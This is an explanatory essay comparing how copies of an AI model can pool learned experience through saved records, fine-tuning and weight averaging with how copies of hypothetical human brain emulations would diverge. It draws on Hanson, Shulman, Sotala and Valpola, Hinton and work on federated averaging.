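# Pooling learned experience across copies of an AI model, compared with emulated people whose copies diverge

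## What copies share and what they learn after copying

Pooling is any process that makes what one copy of a digital worker has learned available to the other copies. Software is easy to copy, so the owner of a program that can do a skilled job can run a thousand copies of it, each with a different working day. Whether the copies can share what they learn depends on the kind of program. A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. AI models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents, are in everyday use. Both can be copied equally well, but an em would learn from its work as a person does, and what it learned would stay in that copy. A copy of an AI model usually keeps nothing from its working day, but a saved record of that day can be used to change every copy that runs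 later.

### Emulations and AI models

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an em as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. An operator copies an em by loading it into blank hardware. The second em has exactly the same memories as the first, but their experiences differ from that moment on. The difference that then builds up between them is called divergence.

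*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and calls a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. On the report's scale for grading brain models, the connections of a pure simulation never change, while a full emulation gains and loses connections with experience, as a living brain does. A fully emulated person would therefore keep learning whether or not their owner wanted them to.

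Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. The first and most computationally intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the trained model, called inference, applies the weights to new material without changing them.

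What a model learned in training is stored in its weights. Its information about the current job is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. This text includes its instructions, the client's documents, the conversation so far and its own working. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as every other copy but its own context. A fleet is all the copies of one model at work during the same period.

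Developers can also train a finished model further. Fine-tuning does this on a narrower set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model that is then trained on a large collection of radiological images. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Both methods matter for pooling because either can turn a record of what happened in one copy's context into a change in weights.

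### Before copying, at work, and back to the others

Copies of a worker share what it learned before it was copied. Each copy then learns other things on the job, which may or may not reach the other copies. It is easy to confuse learning on the job with sharing those lessons among copies, but they are separate.

Ems and AI models can both be trained once and then copied many times. Hanson describes training one em for a job and copying it a million times. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls the same property in AI models "train once, deploy many". Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, although each running instance needs only a few dozen, and they can justify the expense because one training run serves any number of copies. Training that costs $10 million comes to $10,000 per copy for a thousand copies and $10 per copy for a million.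 Epoch AI presents this as an advantage of AI over human workers, but ems would have it too, so it does not distinguish AI models from ems. Ems would even start ahead in one respect, since each would already remember a person's schooling and career.

Ems and copies of an AI model do differ in how they learn at work, and here the em looks better. It would remember its mistakes from one day to the next, get quicker at the dull parts and develop a feel for which figures need a second look. A copy of an AI model can also learn, in a sense. It can read an unfamiliar document, work out what follows and apply the result for as long as the document and the reasoning stay in context, which engineers call in-context learning. But this does not change the model's weights, and the context is lost when the session ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment,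 Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard sequence as of January 2026, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, after which it learns nothing from its conversations with users. The essay's example is a coding assistant that repeats a mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software has looked the name up and placed it in the context without changing the weights.

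Copies of an emulated person therefore diverge permanently, while copies of a fixed model diverge only during a session and start the next one identical, unless someone has given them different notes.

Developers freeze a model's weights partly by choice. Networks tend to lose earlier abilities when they train on new material, a problem called forgetting, and a model that changed every day would change faster than it could be tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to update their own weights after release, identifies lost certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of such updating. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its weights change.

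Copies of an AI model can share a lesson more easily than ems can. An em could tell or show its colleagues what it had learned, but each would have to learn it at its own pace. Nobody knows how to transfer the lesson more directly, and Hanson assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise ems usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. The developer of an AI model can collect records of what the copies did, train on them, test the new version and deploy it, and every copy from then on starts with the lesson in its weights. It takes less work to leave the weights alone and put a note where later copies will read it. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists the context, an external memory and the weights as places where a language model can carry learning forward; the last two outlast the session.

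This pooling doesn't happen automatically, however. The Gradient Flow newsletter essay *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that after a correction, somebody more often patches the instructions and closes the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. A system may accumulate logs this way and still be no better on day 500 than on day one. The essay counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some version of the missing step, turning logged experience into lasting improvement. The possibility is therefore real enough to attract money, but a fleet doesn't benefit from it if its owner saves nothing.

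### A thousand accountants

A thousand copies of one accountant share the same training in tax law, because the training happened before the copying. In March, one copy gets a client who leases her delivery vans, and it comes across a new rule under which such leases count as purchases. It spends two hours reading the official guidance, gets the treatment slightly wrong, and fixes the return after a reviewer points out the mistake.

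If the accountant is an em, that copy now knows the rule. It will handle the next such lease in minutes, and it may also have picked up something harder to write down, such as a habit of reading the back pages of lease contracts. The other 999 copies have learned nothing from this lease. They could learn the rule from a memo, though each would have to spend time reading it and probably wouldn't pick up the habit. The owner could also make new copies of the one that learned, but those would lack whatever the other 999 had learned in the meantime.

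If the accountant is an AI model with fixed weights, the copy applies the rule just as well for the rest of the session. Then the session closes. A week later the client sends a second lease, and the copy that opens the file has the weights it had in January and spends two hours on the guidance again. Suppose, though, that the firm saved the first case, with the reviewer's correction. It can put a note on the rule where all thousand copies will find it, or the developer can train the next version on the case. Later copies then have the rule from the start, provided that the note is clear or the training took. (If the record left out the correction, they may all have the mistake.)

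An example with invented numbers shows how much these outcomes differ. Suppose that over the year, 200 of the thousand copies encounter the rule in five separate sessions each, and that working out the rule takes two hours.

- The ems spend 400 hours, because each of the 200 works the rule out once and then remembers it.
- The AI copies with no saved record spend 2,000 hours, because every one of the 1,000 encounters starts from nothing.
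- The AI copies with a good record, available straight after the first case, spend two hours, plus the cost of writing and reading the note or of retraining and testing the model.

The same AI model takes five times as many hours as the ems if nobody keeps and uses the record, and as little as 1/200 as many if someone does, with nothing else changed. Real cases would fall between these two. Ems would circulate memos, which would reduce their 400 hours. A new version of a model may take months to arrive, and until then each encounter still takes two hours.

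### What researchers can measure

Researchers can test the AI half of this comparison by giving the same model the same tasks with and without its earlier experience and counting the failures. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores agents' past attempts and trains the weights on them while the agents remain in service. On an adversarial task, this training helped more with later scenarios than leaving the experience in context did, and it caused less forgetting. Reusing the stored attempts was critical to learning from few examples. A result on one task is weak evidence for any general ranking of the methods. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a different method, in which agents learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen.

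This is not possible with ems, because no human emulation exists. Emulation has progressed furthest in very small animals. Researchers have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and their models of it reproduce some basic behaviours. For mice and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues place comprehensive emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked the reconstruction of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Storing a map of an entire human brain would take at least two billion terabytes.

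The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human* likewise describes a synapse-level map of the brain's 86 billion neurons as far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. It also describes today's models of individual brains as largely static, a limitation that matters more for a comparison about learning. The Allen Institute, a research centre that took part in the emulation survey, expects a human emulation in perhaps a few decades.

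Newer projects with similar names have different aims. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan, announced on 2 November 2026, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The result would almost certainly be a simulation rather than an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish the two, because scans of this type cannot pick out single neurons. For now, claims about how ems would learn on the job rest on what is known about human learning and on the assumption that a copied brain would keep changing as the original does.

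## How emulated workers learn, and whether their copies could be merged

Most forecasts about em workers also rest on the assumption, which Hanson states in a talk about his book, that ems are opaque. An owner can only switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower. People don't know how to edit the file, so they can't combine one em's musical skill with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. If that is right, two copies that have learned different things can't become one copy that knows both.

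Hanson treats opacity as a simplification that lets him reach concrete conclusions. His reasoning for it predates the book. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares making an em, which he then called an upload, to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the equivalent of the language is the way each small unit, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its neighbours. A team that could model every unit and reproduce every connection would have a working emulation of a contract lawyer without knowing which parts of the model held the lawyer's knowledge of contract law.

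Hanson allows some exceptions to the assumption. His picture of the em labour market includes the limited tweaks mentioned earlier, about a thousand in all. A tweak might work like a stimulant drug, but it would not carry a lesson from one em to another. He also did not expect opacity to last for ever. In his 1994 essay, he lists merging distinct copies among the advances that would end the period he was describing.

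### Training one em and copying it at its peak

An owner who can't edit an em can still choose which moment of its life to copy. The owner trains one em for a job and saves its state along the way. Hanson expects that ems could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of the em's experienced time. The owner then chooses one of these saved states as the template for new copies.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests finding the saved state in which an emulated worker was most productive, before fatigue, distraction or boredom set in, and starting every short task from that state. After each task, the owner would delete the copy and run a fresh one on the same hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

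Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which reviews Hanson's book, illustrates the idea with a surgeon who does five operations a day. The hospital saves her state one morning after she has slept well. A copy made from that save operates until it begins to tire, and the hospital then replaces it with another, so she never needs to sleep again. This works only for jobs in which nothing has to carry over from one day to the next.

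Hanson calls a short-lived copy of this type a spur. An owner makes a spur at the start of a workday and ends it, or retires it to a much slower speed, by the end of the day. Many spur tasks would take about a subjective hour because, according to a passage from the book quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%. Six minutes of rest would restore it, but a spur can end instead of resting. Hanson estimates that most ems in existence at any one time would be spurs.

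According to Hanson, spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Some of his other figures suggest that the saving comes from not paying for the hours an em runs without working. He describes ems as working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and elsewhere at least half of their waking hours, which would be 8 hours for an em that sleeps 8. An em that works 12 hours in 24 needs two hours of running for each hour of work, and one that works 8 hours needs three. A spur needs only a little more than one, because it starts out rested and never sleeps.

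When a spur of the accountant spends two hours working out the lease rule for the vans and then ends, the owner has a finished tax return but nobody who knows how to do the next one. A firm staffed by such spurs is like a firm that runs an AI model with fixed weights and keeps no records. If most ems are spurs, then most em labour doesn't accumulate experience either, and only the minority who carry on to the next day have the em's advantage in learning on the job.

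Whether the saving is worth the loss depends on how often a lesson comes up again. In the earlier invented example, 200 copies met the lease rule five times each. Long-lived ems would each work it out once, taking 400 hours of work in total, or 800 to 1,200 hours of running time with rest included. Spurs would work it out all 1,000 times, taking about 2,000 hours of running time. Long-lived ems therefore need less running time for the leases alone. Across a whole job, however, they would need less than spurs only if learning cut the hours of work by more than a half to two-thirds, and in a settled trade it may not cut them that much.

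Shulman describes a compromise in which the owner lets an em absorb the information a job requires, saves it again, and makes the short-lived copies from the new save. The accounting firm could let one em work out the lease rule, then use copies of that em for every later lease. But if a different copy has meanwhile learned an equally awkward rule about family trusts, the firm has one template that knows leases and another that knows trusts. A client with both leases and trusts will get an accountant who has to learn one of the rules again, unless somebody has written it down.

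Spurs would forget people as well as rules. A colleague who explained something to a spur yesterday would be annoyed to find that today's copy had never heard it. Hanson therefore expects owners to copy whole teams together and to end or retire them together, so that teammates at least forget the same things.

### The plumber's two hours

An example in Hanson's talk shows how much experience this way of working discards. An em plumber remembers 20 years in which he never worked more than two hours a day. But whenever he was ready for work, someone made a thousand copies of him. Each copy did a two-hour job and only one went on to the next day, so the plumber remembers just two of the 2,000 hours his copies worked each day.

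Over 20 years of such days, he would remember 14,600 hours of plumbing, roughly what a person gets in seven years of full-time work. His copies would have worked 14.6 million hours. Hanson tells the story to show that an em can feel leisured while working more than 99% of the time, but it also means that 99.9% of the experience is lost. If one copy discovers that a certain make of valve cracks when a plumber tightens it fully, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the surviving plumber never finds out, unless the copy leaves him a note.

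How much this loss of experience matters depends on the trade. After a few years, most plumbing jobs resemble earlier ones, so losing 999 copies' experience of blocked sinks matters little. The serious loss is experience with rare faults, which one plumber might see once in a career but a thousand copies might together see every week. The owner could keep the copy that had the most instructive day instead of choosing one at random, but would still lose what the others learned.

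### Why experienced ems retire

Hanson argues that even the copy that carries on can't keep learning indefinitely, because brains, like other complex systems that adapt, grow inflexible as they fit themselves to particular surroundings. In the talk he compares this to old software, which becomes fragile and hard to change after programmers have patched it for many special cases. People likewise move from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, to crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have built up. An em would eventually retire, probably to a much slower and cheaper speed, and a slightly younger version of the same em, trained in slightly newer ways, would replace it.

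Hanson has given several figures for how long this takes. In the talk, he puts an em's career at perhaps a century. According to the summary of his book, ems retire within a few subjective centuries. In 1994 he thought that ems might reach their capacity after a few hundred or a few thousand years, and might then go mad in some unknown way or just become less able to learn.

No evidence can yet settle how long ems would stay adaptable. Nobody has lived for 200 years, and an old person's brain has both aged as tissue and accumulated a great deal of experience. An em would also accumulate experience, but its hardware could be replaced. Ems could therefore stay adaptable for much longer than Hanson supposes if most human inflexibility comes from ageing tissue, but new hardware won't help if it comes from the experience itself.

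Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it experiences a subjective century in 36.5 days. He expects such an em to need little retraining during its career, because the outside world hardly changes in that time.

An owner can't avoid this limit by copying, since a copy of an inflexible em is just as inflexible. The owner has to retrain a template saved at an earlier age, and loses the use of everything the older em learned in the meantime when that em retires. Hanson drew this conclusion in 1994, when he suggested that investments in training might be confined to backups saved below some critical age. An owner would probably keep both early and late templates, because the late one knows more but the early one can learn more. Merging, if it were possible, would be an obvious way to give the younger em what the older one knew.

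### Selecting the best copy instead

Shulman proposes improving ems without merging them, by teaching thousands or millions of copies of one em with different methods, testing them all, and using the best performer as the template for the next generation. The rest would be deleted to free their hardware for the next round. He expects gains of this type to matter more than the gain from working only at peak alertness, because peak alertness gives a one-time gain while better education can build on itself.

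The method resembles pooling in that many copies have experiences and the next generation benefits, but it keeps only one copy's learning. If each of a thousand copies learns ten things that no other copy learned, together they have learned 10,000 things. The next template gains only the ten that the selected copy learned, or perhaps 15 if that copy was unusually quick. Adding copies improves the odds that one of them does very well, but it doesn't combine what different copies learned.

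Suppose a course raises a copy's output by 10 points on average, and the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2 points. The best of a thousand copies will then gain about 16.5 points and the best of a million about 19.7, so training a thousand times as many copies adds a little over 3 points. If the owner instead keeps to a thousand copies but varies the teaching enough to double the standard deviation to 4 points, the best copy will gain about 23.

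This arithmetic probably explains Hanson's remark, in his summary, that ems want high variance in productivity among trainees and low variance among workers. A trainee who turns out badly costs the owner only the price of the training, because the owner can copy a better trainee instead. High variance among workers would mean that bad workers were doing jobs alongside good ones. Hanson therefore expects an em at its peak to remember a hard-working youth full of varied experiences, followed by a more leisurely and uniform recent past.

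Selection can build up several skills if the em learns them one after another. An owner could find the copy that learned tax law best, put a thousand copies of it through a course in trusts, and then select the best of those, which would know both subjects. But each round takes subjective time. In a career of a century, an em could take at most 50 two-year courses in a row, however many copies the owner ran.

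Shulman's experiment does produce one result that can be used across ems, which is knowledge about how to teach them. If the copies taught by a certain method do better, the owner can write the method down and use it on other ems. Shulman notes that some methods would depend on the quirks of the em in the experiment, while others would work on unrelated ems. Even when a method works on other ems, each new em still has to take the course.

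Shulman also suggested that groups of like-minded copies might come to dominate the em economy, partly because they could keep their members' loyalties from drifting by regularly replacing members with fresh copies. Hanson replied in 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a group may innovate far less if one central em makes only short-lived copies. When copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the em that specialises in it. Hanson presented the difficulty of merging as a possibility and gave no mechanism that would prevent it.

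### Three ways of joining minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, argue that a merge is possible in principle. They describe "coalescence", in which connections between brains let each mind recall what the others know. It could range from an occasional exchange of information to complete fusion. For example, an economist who joined with a physicist might notice a useful link between their subjects that only someone with a deep knowledge of both would see. Without coalescence, the physicist could explain her half to the economist, but neither would know there was anything to explain. Memos between copies have the same weakness, since a copy writes down only what it realises the others need.

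The simplest way to merge minds that Sotala and Valpola describe is to connect living brains directly. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and they estimate that a link between two people would need at least millions. The implants they surveyed in 2012 had about a hundred electrodes at most. Split-brain surgery, which cuts the fibres between the halves, produces two separate streams of consciousness, so they expect that joining two brains would probably produce one mind with a single focus of attention. If somebody then cut the link, each brain would lose access to what the other knew. This method is therefore no use to an employer who wants a thousand accountants working separately.

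Another route is an exocortex, an artificial extension that a person's brain gradually learns to use as part of itself. People could connect their exocortices to one another. Sotala and Valpola think a suitable design could support several trains of thought at once, all with access to one memory, which a biological brain can't do because the patterns of activity would interfere with one another. Such a design would be much closer to what an employer would want.

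The remaining route to connecting two brains is to emulate them first. If emulations of Albert and Bob run on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no different from adding a connection within Albert. This has been described as a fairly straightforward problem in computer science. Ems would already be running on computers, so connecting them wouldn't require making millions of tiny electrodes.

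Adding the connections is easier than learning to use them, though. Sotala and Valpola themselves say that each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has to learn from experience what the signals from other areas mean. They expect a brain and an exocortex to take at least days to grow together, and more probably months or years. Albert's neurons would receive Bob's signals at once but would be unable to use them for some time.

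Merging two copies of an emulated person, Albert, should be easier than merging Albert with a different person, Bob, because the copies' corresponding neurons did the same job until the day of copying. A long separation would reduce that advantage.

Much of the evidence in the paper concerns the brain's ability to adapt to new inputs. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive camera images as a pattern of touch on the tongue come to experience it as something like sight. Sotala and Valpola also point out that memories move within a brain. Some mammals sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the sleeping half doesn't remember what happened until both halves have been awake together. These findings support the idea that linked brains would learn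 to use each other. But this kind of learning looks more like very fast teaching than merging, because in every case the receiving tissue learned through its own activity. None of the findings shows a brain adopting changes that another brain had already made.

### Adding up the changes

In Sotala and Valpola's most direct proposal for pooling, a group mind's trains of thought share one set of synapses from the beginning. If the group mind stores memories as a brain does, in the strengths of its synapses, then giving every train of thought access to every memory means combining the synaptic changes that each of them produces. With shared synapses, each lesson is stored as it happens, and the next lesson builds on it.

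Copies that have already diverged are a harder case. If *w* is the synapse strengths in the template, and *a* and *b* are the changes in copies A and B since copying, then A now has strengths *w* + *a* and B has *w* + *b*. The obvious merge is *w* + *a* + *b*, which would work well if the two copies had changed different synapses that had little to do with each other.

Adding the two copies' changes together could fail in several ways. If A strengthened a synapse while learning about leases and B weakened the same one while learning about trusts, the sum would cancel both changes. Even when the changes are to different synapses, their effects on behaviour don't simply add. Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as two medicines can. Brains also grow new connections and lose old ones, so after a few years some connections in A would have no counterpart in B.

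No one knows how common these failures would be, because there are no human ems to test merging on. *Coalescing Minds* contains no experiments and acknowledges that it leaves out many details of implementation. It also relies on a contested claim that most of the cortex runs variations on one basic procedure.

They also list reasons why a merge might not happen even if it were technically possible. Two minds may want different things, or think they want the same thing and find out otherwise after merging. Either may be unwilling to lose its separate identity, or suspect that someone has planted a flaw in the other. Lawmakers or courts would have to decide whether the merged mind is bound by its predecessors' contracts, and whether those predecessors have died.

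Some of these objections are weaker between copies of one em, because the copies began with the same values and have good reason to trust each other, at least for a while. Privacy would remain a problem. If a thousand copies of an accountant each served different clients, merging them would give one mind the secrets of all those clients, who didn't agree to that. An accountant might have to refuse the merge for that reason alone.

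### Moving a skill, or a thought

An owner might settle for copying one skill between minds and leaving the rest of each mind alone. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes self-contained skill modules that digital minds could share. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could give the module to all the others. In the extreme case, a population would keep nearly all of its skills in a few shared modules, and each mind would learn very little for itself. A firm would then copy the lease module from one accountant to the other 999.

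Sotala says this depends on whether skills can be separated in this way, and that the advantage shrinks if minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify. He expects this to be more of a problem for ems than for AI, which engineers can design to be easy to modify. Human skills in particular may be hard to separate. Handling a lease draws on reading, arithmetic, a memory of similar clients and a sense of when something looks odd, and the accountant uses all of these for other things too. The rule itself might be easy to extract, but it could already be shared in a memo. The habit of checking the back pages of a contract seems much harder to extract.

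Hanson allows one direct channel between ems despite his opacity assumption. Ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states of activity. He expects teammates to permit this and to use software to hide their feelings from outsiders. This mind reading should work best between recent copies of the same em, whose brain areas still match closely.

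Surface mind reading would convey what a copy is thinking at the moment, so the accountant who understands leases could think through an example while a colleague followed along. That could be much quicker than writing a memo and could convey some of what she would find hard to put into words. But it would not transfer her stored knowledge. The colleague would have to form his own memory of the session, as with any lesson, and each of a thousand colleagues would have to take the time to do the same.

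### What a merge would require

Researchers have not yet mapped a whole human brain synapse by synapse, but an em would not need mapping because it would already be a file. The owner of two copies could immediately subtract one file from the other to get an exact list of everything that had changed since copying.

The list of changes would be very long and would mix the lease rule with a song the accountant heard, an argument with a colleague and the effects of a bad night's sleep. Moving only the rule would require knowing which changes made it up. Moving everything would require a way to combine changes that kept both copies' lessons working. Either method would also need a test that could distinguish a sane, competent accountant from one who will break down in six months. These are all gaps in knowledge, and no one has pointed to a law of physics or logic that prevents filling them.

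Some obstacles to merging copies would remain even if we understood brains completely. If one copy learned to trust a certain supplier and another learned to distrust him, a merge can't preserve both lessons unchanged. Some person or process would have to choose between them, or find out that the supplier is honest about prices but not about delivery dates. A brain of fixed size also has a finite number of synapses, so it can't hold a thousand working lives in full detail.

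If Hanson is right that accumulating experience makes minds inflexible, this would further limit merging. A thousand copies that work for a year have 1,000 years of experience between them, more than the century or few centuries he allows for a career. An em that absorbed all of it might have to retire immediately. An owner would therefore want to merge only a small selection of lessons, which requires knowing where those lessons are stored.

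The argument from opacity depends mostly on how long em brains would remain poorly understood, and Hanson's own scenario weakens it. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, but to seem like millennia to ems running a thousand times faster than people. Em brain scientists would have all that time to study subjects whose every state they could save, alter and run again. They might not even need a theory, since Sotala and Valpola, following Shulman, point out that ems willing to be experimented on could try one merging procedure after another, keeping the successes and deleting the failures. An em who regarded deletion as no worse than brief amnesia might agree to this.

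Hanson could reply that evolution didn't select for brains that are easy to understand, and that an experiment is slow if the damage takes years to show. He also expects the em economy to grow less through innovation than through adding more ems. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the first ems would be opaque, but it is less plausible that they would stay opaque through thousands of subjective years of study. His 1994 essay didn't assume that they would, since it ended the era when merging began.

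### Ems beside language models

When Hanson wrote about ems, he contrasted them with AI that programmers would have to design and write. In his talk he reported that experienced AI researchers typically put the past 20 years' progress at 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities, which implied that reaching them would take another two to four centuries. AI has advanced far faster than that through language models, which were neither scanned from a brain nor given their knowledge line by line by programmers. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Hanson compared ems with language models and human brains with legacy software, and the discussion later covered merging language models and rot in software and brains.

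His description of an opaque em also fits a language model well. The owner can run, stop, copy and erase the model, but usually can't say which weights contain a given fact. Copies of AI models can still pool what they learn, so opacity alone wouldn't prevent ems from doing the same.

The important difference is that a developer can train a model on records from any or all of its copies without knowing where in the weights the lessons end up.

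The only comparable way for an em to learn from its copies' experience is to live through it. An owner could put one em through the working days of a thousand copies in turn, perhaps as simulations built from recordings, and it would learn from them as it learned from its own. But each day of the copies' work would take the em a thousand days to relive, so a century-long career of about 36,500 days would cover only about 36 days of their work.

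Developers can also try the sum *w* + *a* + *b* on an AI model today, because they have the template, the changed copies and a quick way to test the result.

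## Combining the weight changes of separate copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks being able to combine weight changes makes digital minds a better form of intelligence than ours. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he describes thousands of identical digital agents that study different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

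Hinton gave figures for the comparison when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell interviewed him for the podcast *Machine Learning*. If a network has a trillion weights, its copies exchange something like a trillion bits each time they share, while a sentence carries perhaps a hundred. The ratio is ten billion to one, and Hinton concludes that AI models are billions of times better at sharing than people are. In a 2025 lecture for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series, he said millions of times. These figures are rough illustrations, and nobody has measured the ratio.

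### Bits sent and lessons learned

Hinton's figures count the numbers that copies send one another, and copies can send far more than they learn. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that a weight update never contains more information than the data behind it. Suppose the accountant's full record of the van lease, including the reviewer's correction, runs to 5,000 words. That is about 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits as a plain text file. The update from this record may be a trillion numbers long, but anyone with the same model could recompute all of them from the text. If another copy then sends an update from a nearly identical lease, the fleet receives a trillion more numbers but learns almost nothing new.

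A sentence can also be worth much more than its hundred bits to someone who knows the subject. For example, a tax accountant who learns in one sentence that certain van leases now count as purchases may prepare hundreds of returns differently, because she already knows how to treat a purchase.

Hinton's argument still has force without the ratio. Copies can exchange weight changes without identifying what they have learned or putting it into words, so they may be able to pass on habits such as reading the back pages of a contract. Hinton expects the advantage of sharing to grow as AI agents do more in the real world. A faster computer can process stored images sooner, but clients will still take as long to answer a letter. But a thousand agents working at once can gain a thousand days' experience of clients in one day.

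### One step on everybody's data

At each training step, the training algorithm measures the loss, which is the model's average error on a batch of examples. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Finally, it moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the weights move.

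If a thousand copies with the same weights each compute an average gradient over 100 cases, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient that one copy would have computed over all 100,000 cases. If every copy applies this average, the copies stay identical and each has taken a step based on all the cases. The result is the same if each copy takes one step with its own gradient and the developer then averages the weights. When some copies have more cases than others, their gradients need to count for more in the average.

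This equality fails as soon as the copies take a second step without sharing, because each copy then computes its gradient at its own weights, which differ from the other copies' weights.

A network with a single weight can show the effect. The weight starts at 0, and two copies train on equal numbers of cases. The best weight is 10 for copy A's cases and 0 for copy B's, but the same distance from the best weight adds nine times as much loss on A's cases. (A's loss is 4.5(*w* − 10)² and B's is 0.5*w*².) The best weight for all the cases together is 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, copies that average after every step move the weight to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and eventually to 9. If they each train alone to the end, A reaches 10, B stays at 0, and the average is 5. The finished weights contain no record of how quickly each copy's loss rises away from its best weight, so the average counts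 both copies equally. If the copies average after every two steps, the weight settles at about 8.4.

### Averaging less often

Sharing after every step requires a lot of communication. McMahan and colleagues wanted to train on data held on people's phones, and they assumed the phones could upload at most about a megabyte a second. At that speed, one of Hinton's trillion-bit exchanges would take about 35 hours.

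Their solution, federated averaging, lets each phone take many steps between exchanges. A server sends the current weights to a selection of phones. Each phone trains on its own data and returns its new weights, and the server combines them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from phone *k*, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and *n* is the total across all the phones taking part. A phone with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as one with 100. The server then sends out the new average, and the next round begins.

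A network with two weights shows how one round of averaging affects what the copies learned separately. In this example, the template's weights are (0, 0), and the copies have equal amounts of data.

| What the copies learned | Copy A's change | Copy B's change | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compatible lessons | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| The same lesson | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
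| Opposed lessons | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If copy A has learned about leases and copy B about trusts, averaging their weight changes halves what each learned, while adding them keeps both changes in full. If both copies have learned about leases, averaging gives a change of the right size and adding makes it too large. Neither method can preserve both changes when they push the same weight in opposite directions. Both methods do worse in a larger fleet. If only one of a thousand accountant copies has met the lease rule, averaging keeps a thousandth of its change. Adding keeps all of it, but makes any change that the whole fleet shares a thousand times too large.

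Federated averaging works in spite of this because it repeats the training and averaging. After the first round, A still makes mistakes on its leases, so it trains on them again. If A fully relearns the lesson each time and B's training doesn't change that weight, the shared weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1. This can be slow for rare lessons. When one copy in a thousand has the lesson, the shared weight takes about 690 rounds to reach 0.5.

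A firm that let its copies learn separately for a year and then averaged them once would get none of this correction. McMahan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-off average can, in the worst case, be no better than a single copy trained alone. Those proofs cover mathematically simple problems in which every copy has a representative sample of the data, so the firm could do worse.

McMahan and colleagues tested repeated averaging by dividing images of handwritten digits among 100 simulated phones. When each phone had a random mix of digits and contributed one gradient per round, training took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. It took 18 rounds when each phone made 20 passes through its own images in small batches between exchanges. When most phones had images of just two digits, the same change reduced the number of rounds only from 483 to 173, and one setting with less training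 between exchanges raised it to 1,000.

Differences in the data don't always do this much harm. The team also trained a small language model on Shakespeare's plays, treating each speaking role as a phone, and reduced the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41. In a larger test on social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, the number fell from 820 to 35. But the Shakespeare model sometimes stopped improving or got worse when the phones trained for too long between exchanges.

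Developers have since used the same idea to train larger language models across distant data centres. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, eight groups of chips each took hundreds of training steps between exchanges of weight changes. The method performed as well as ordinary synchronised training with about 500 times less communication.

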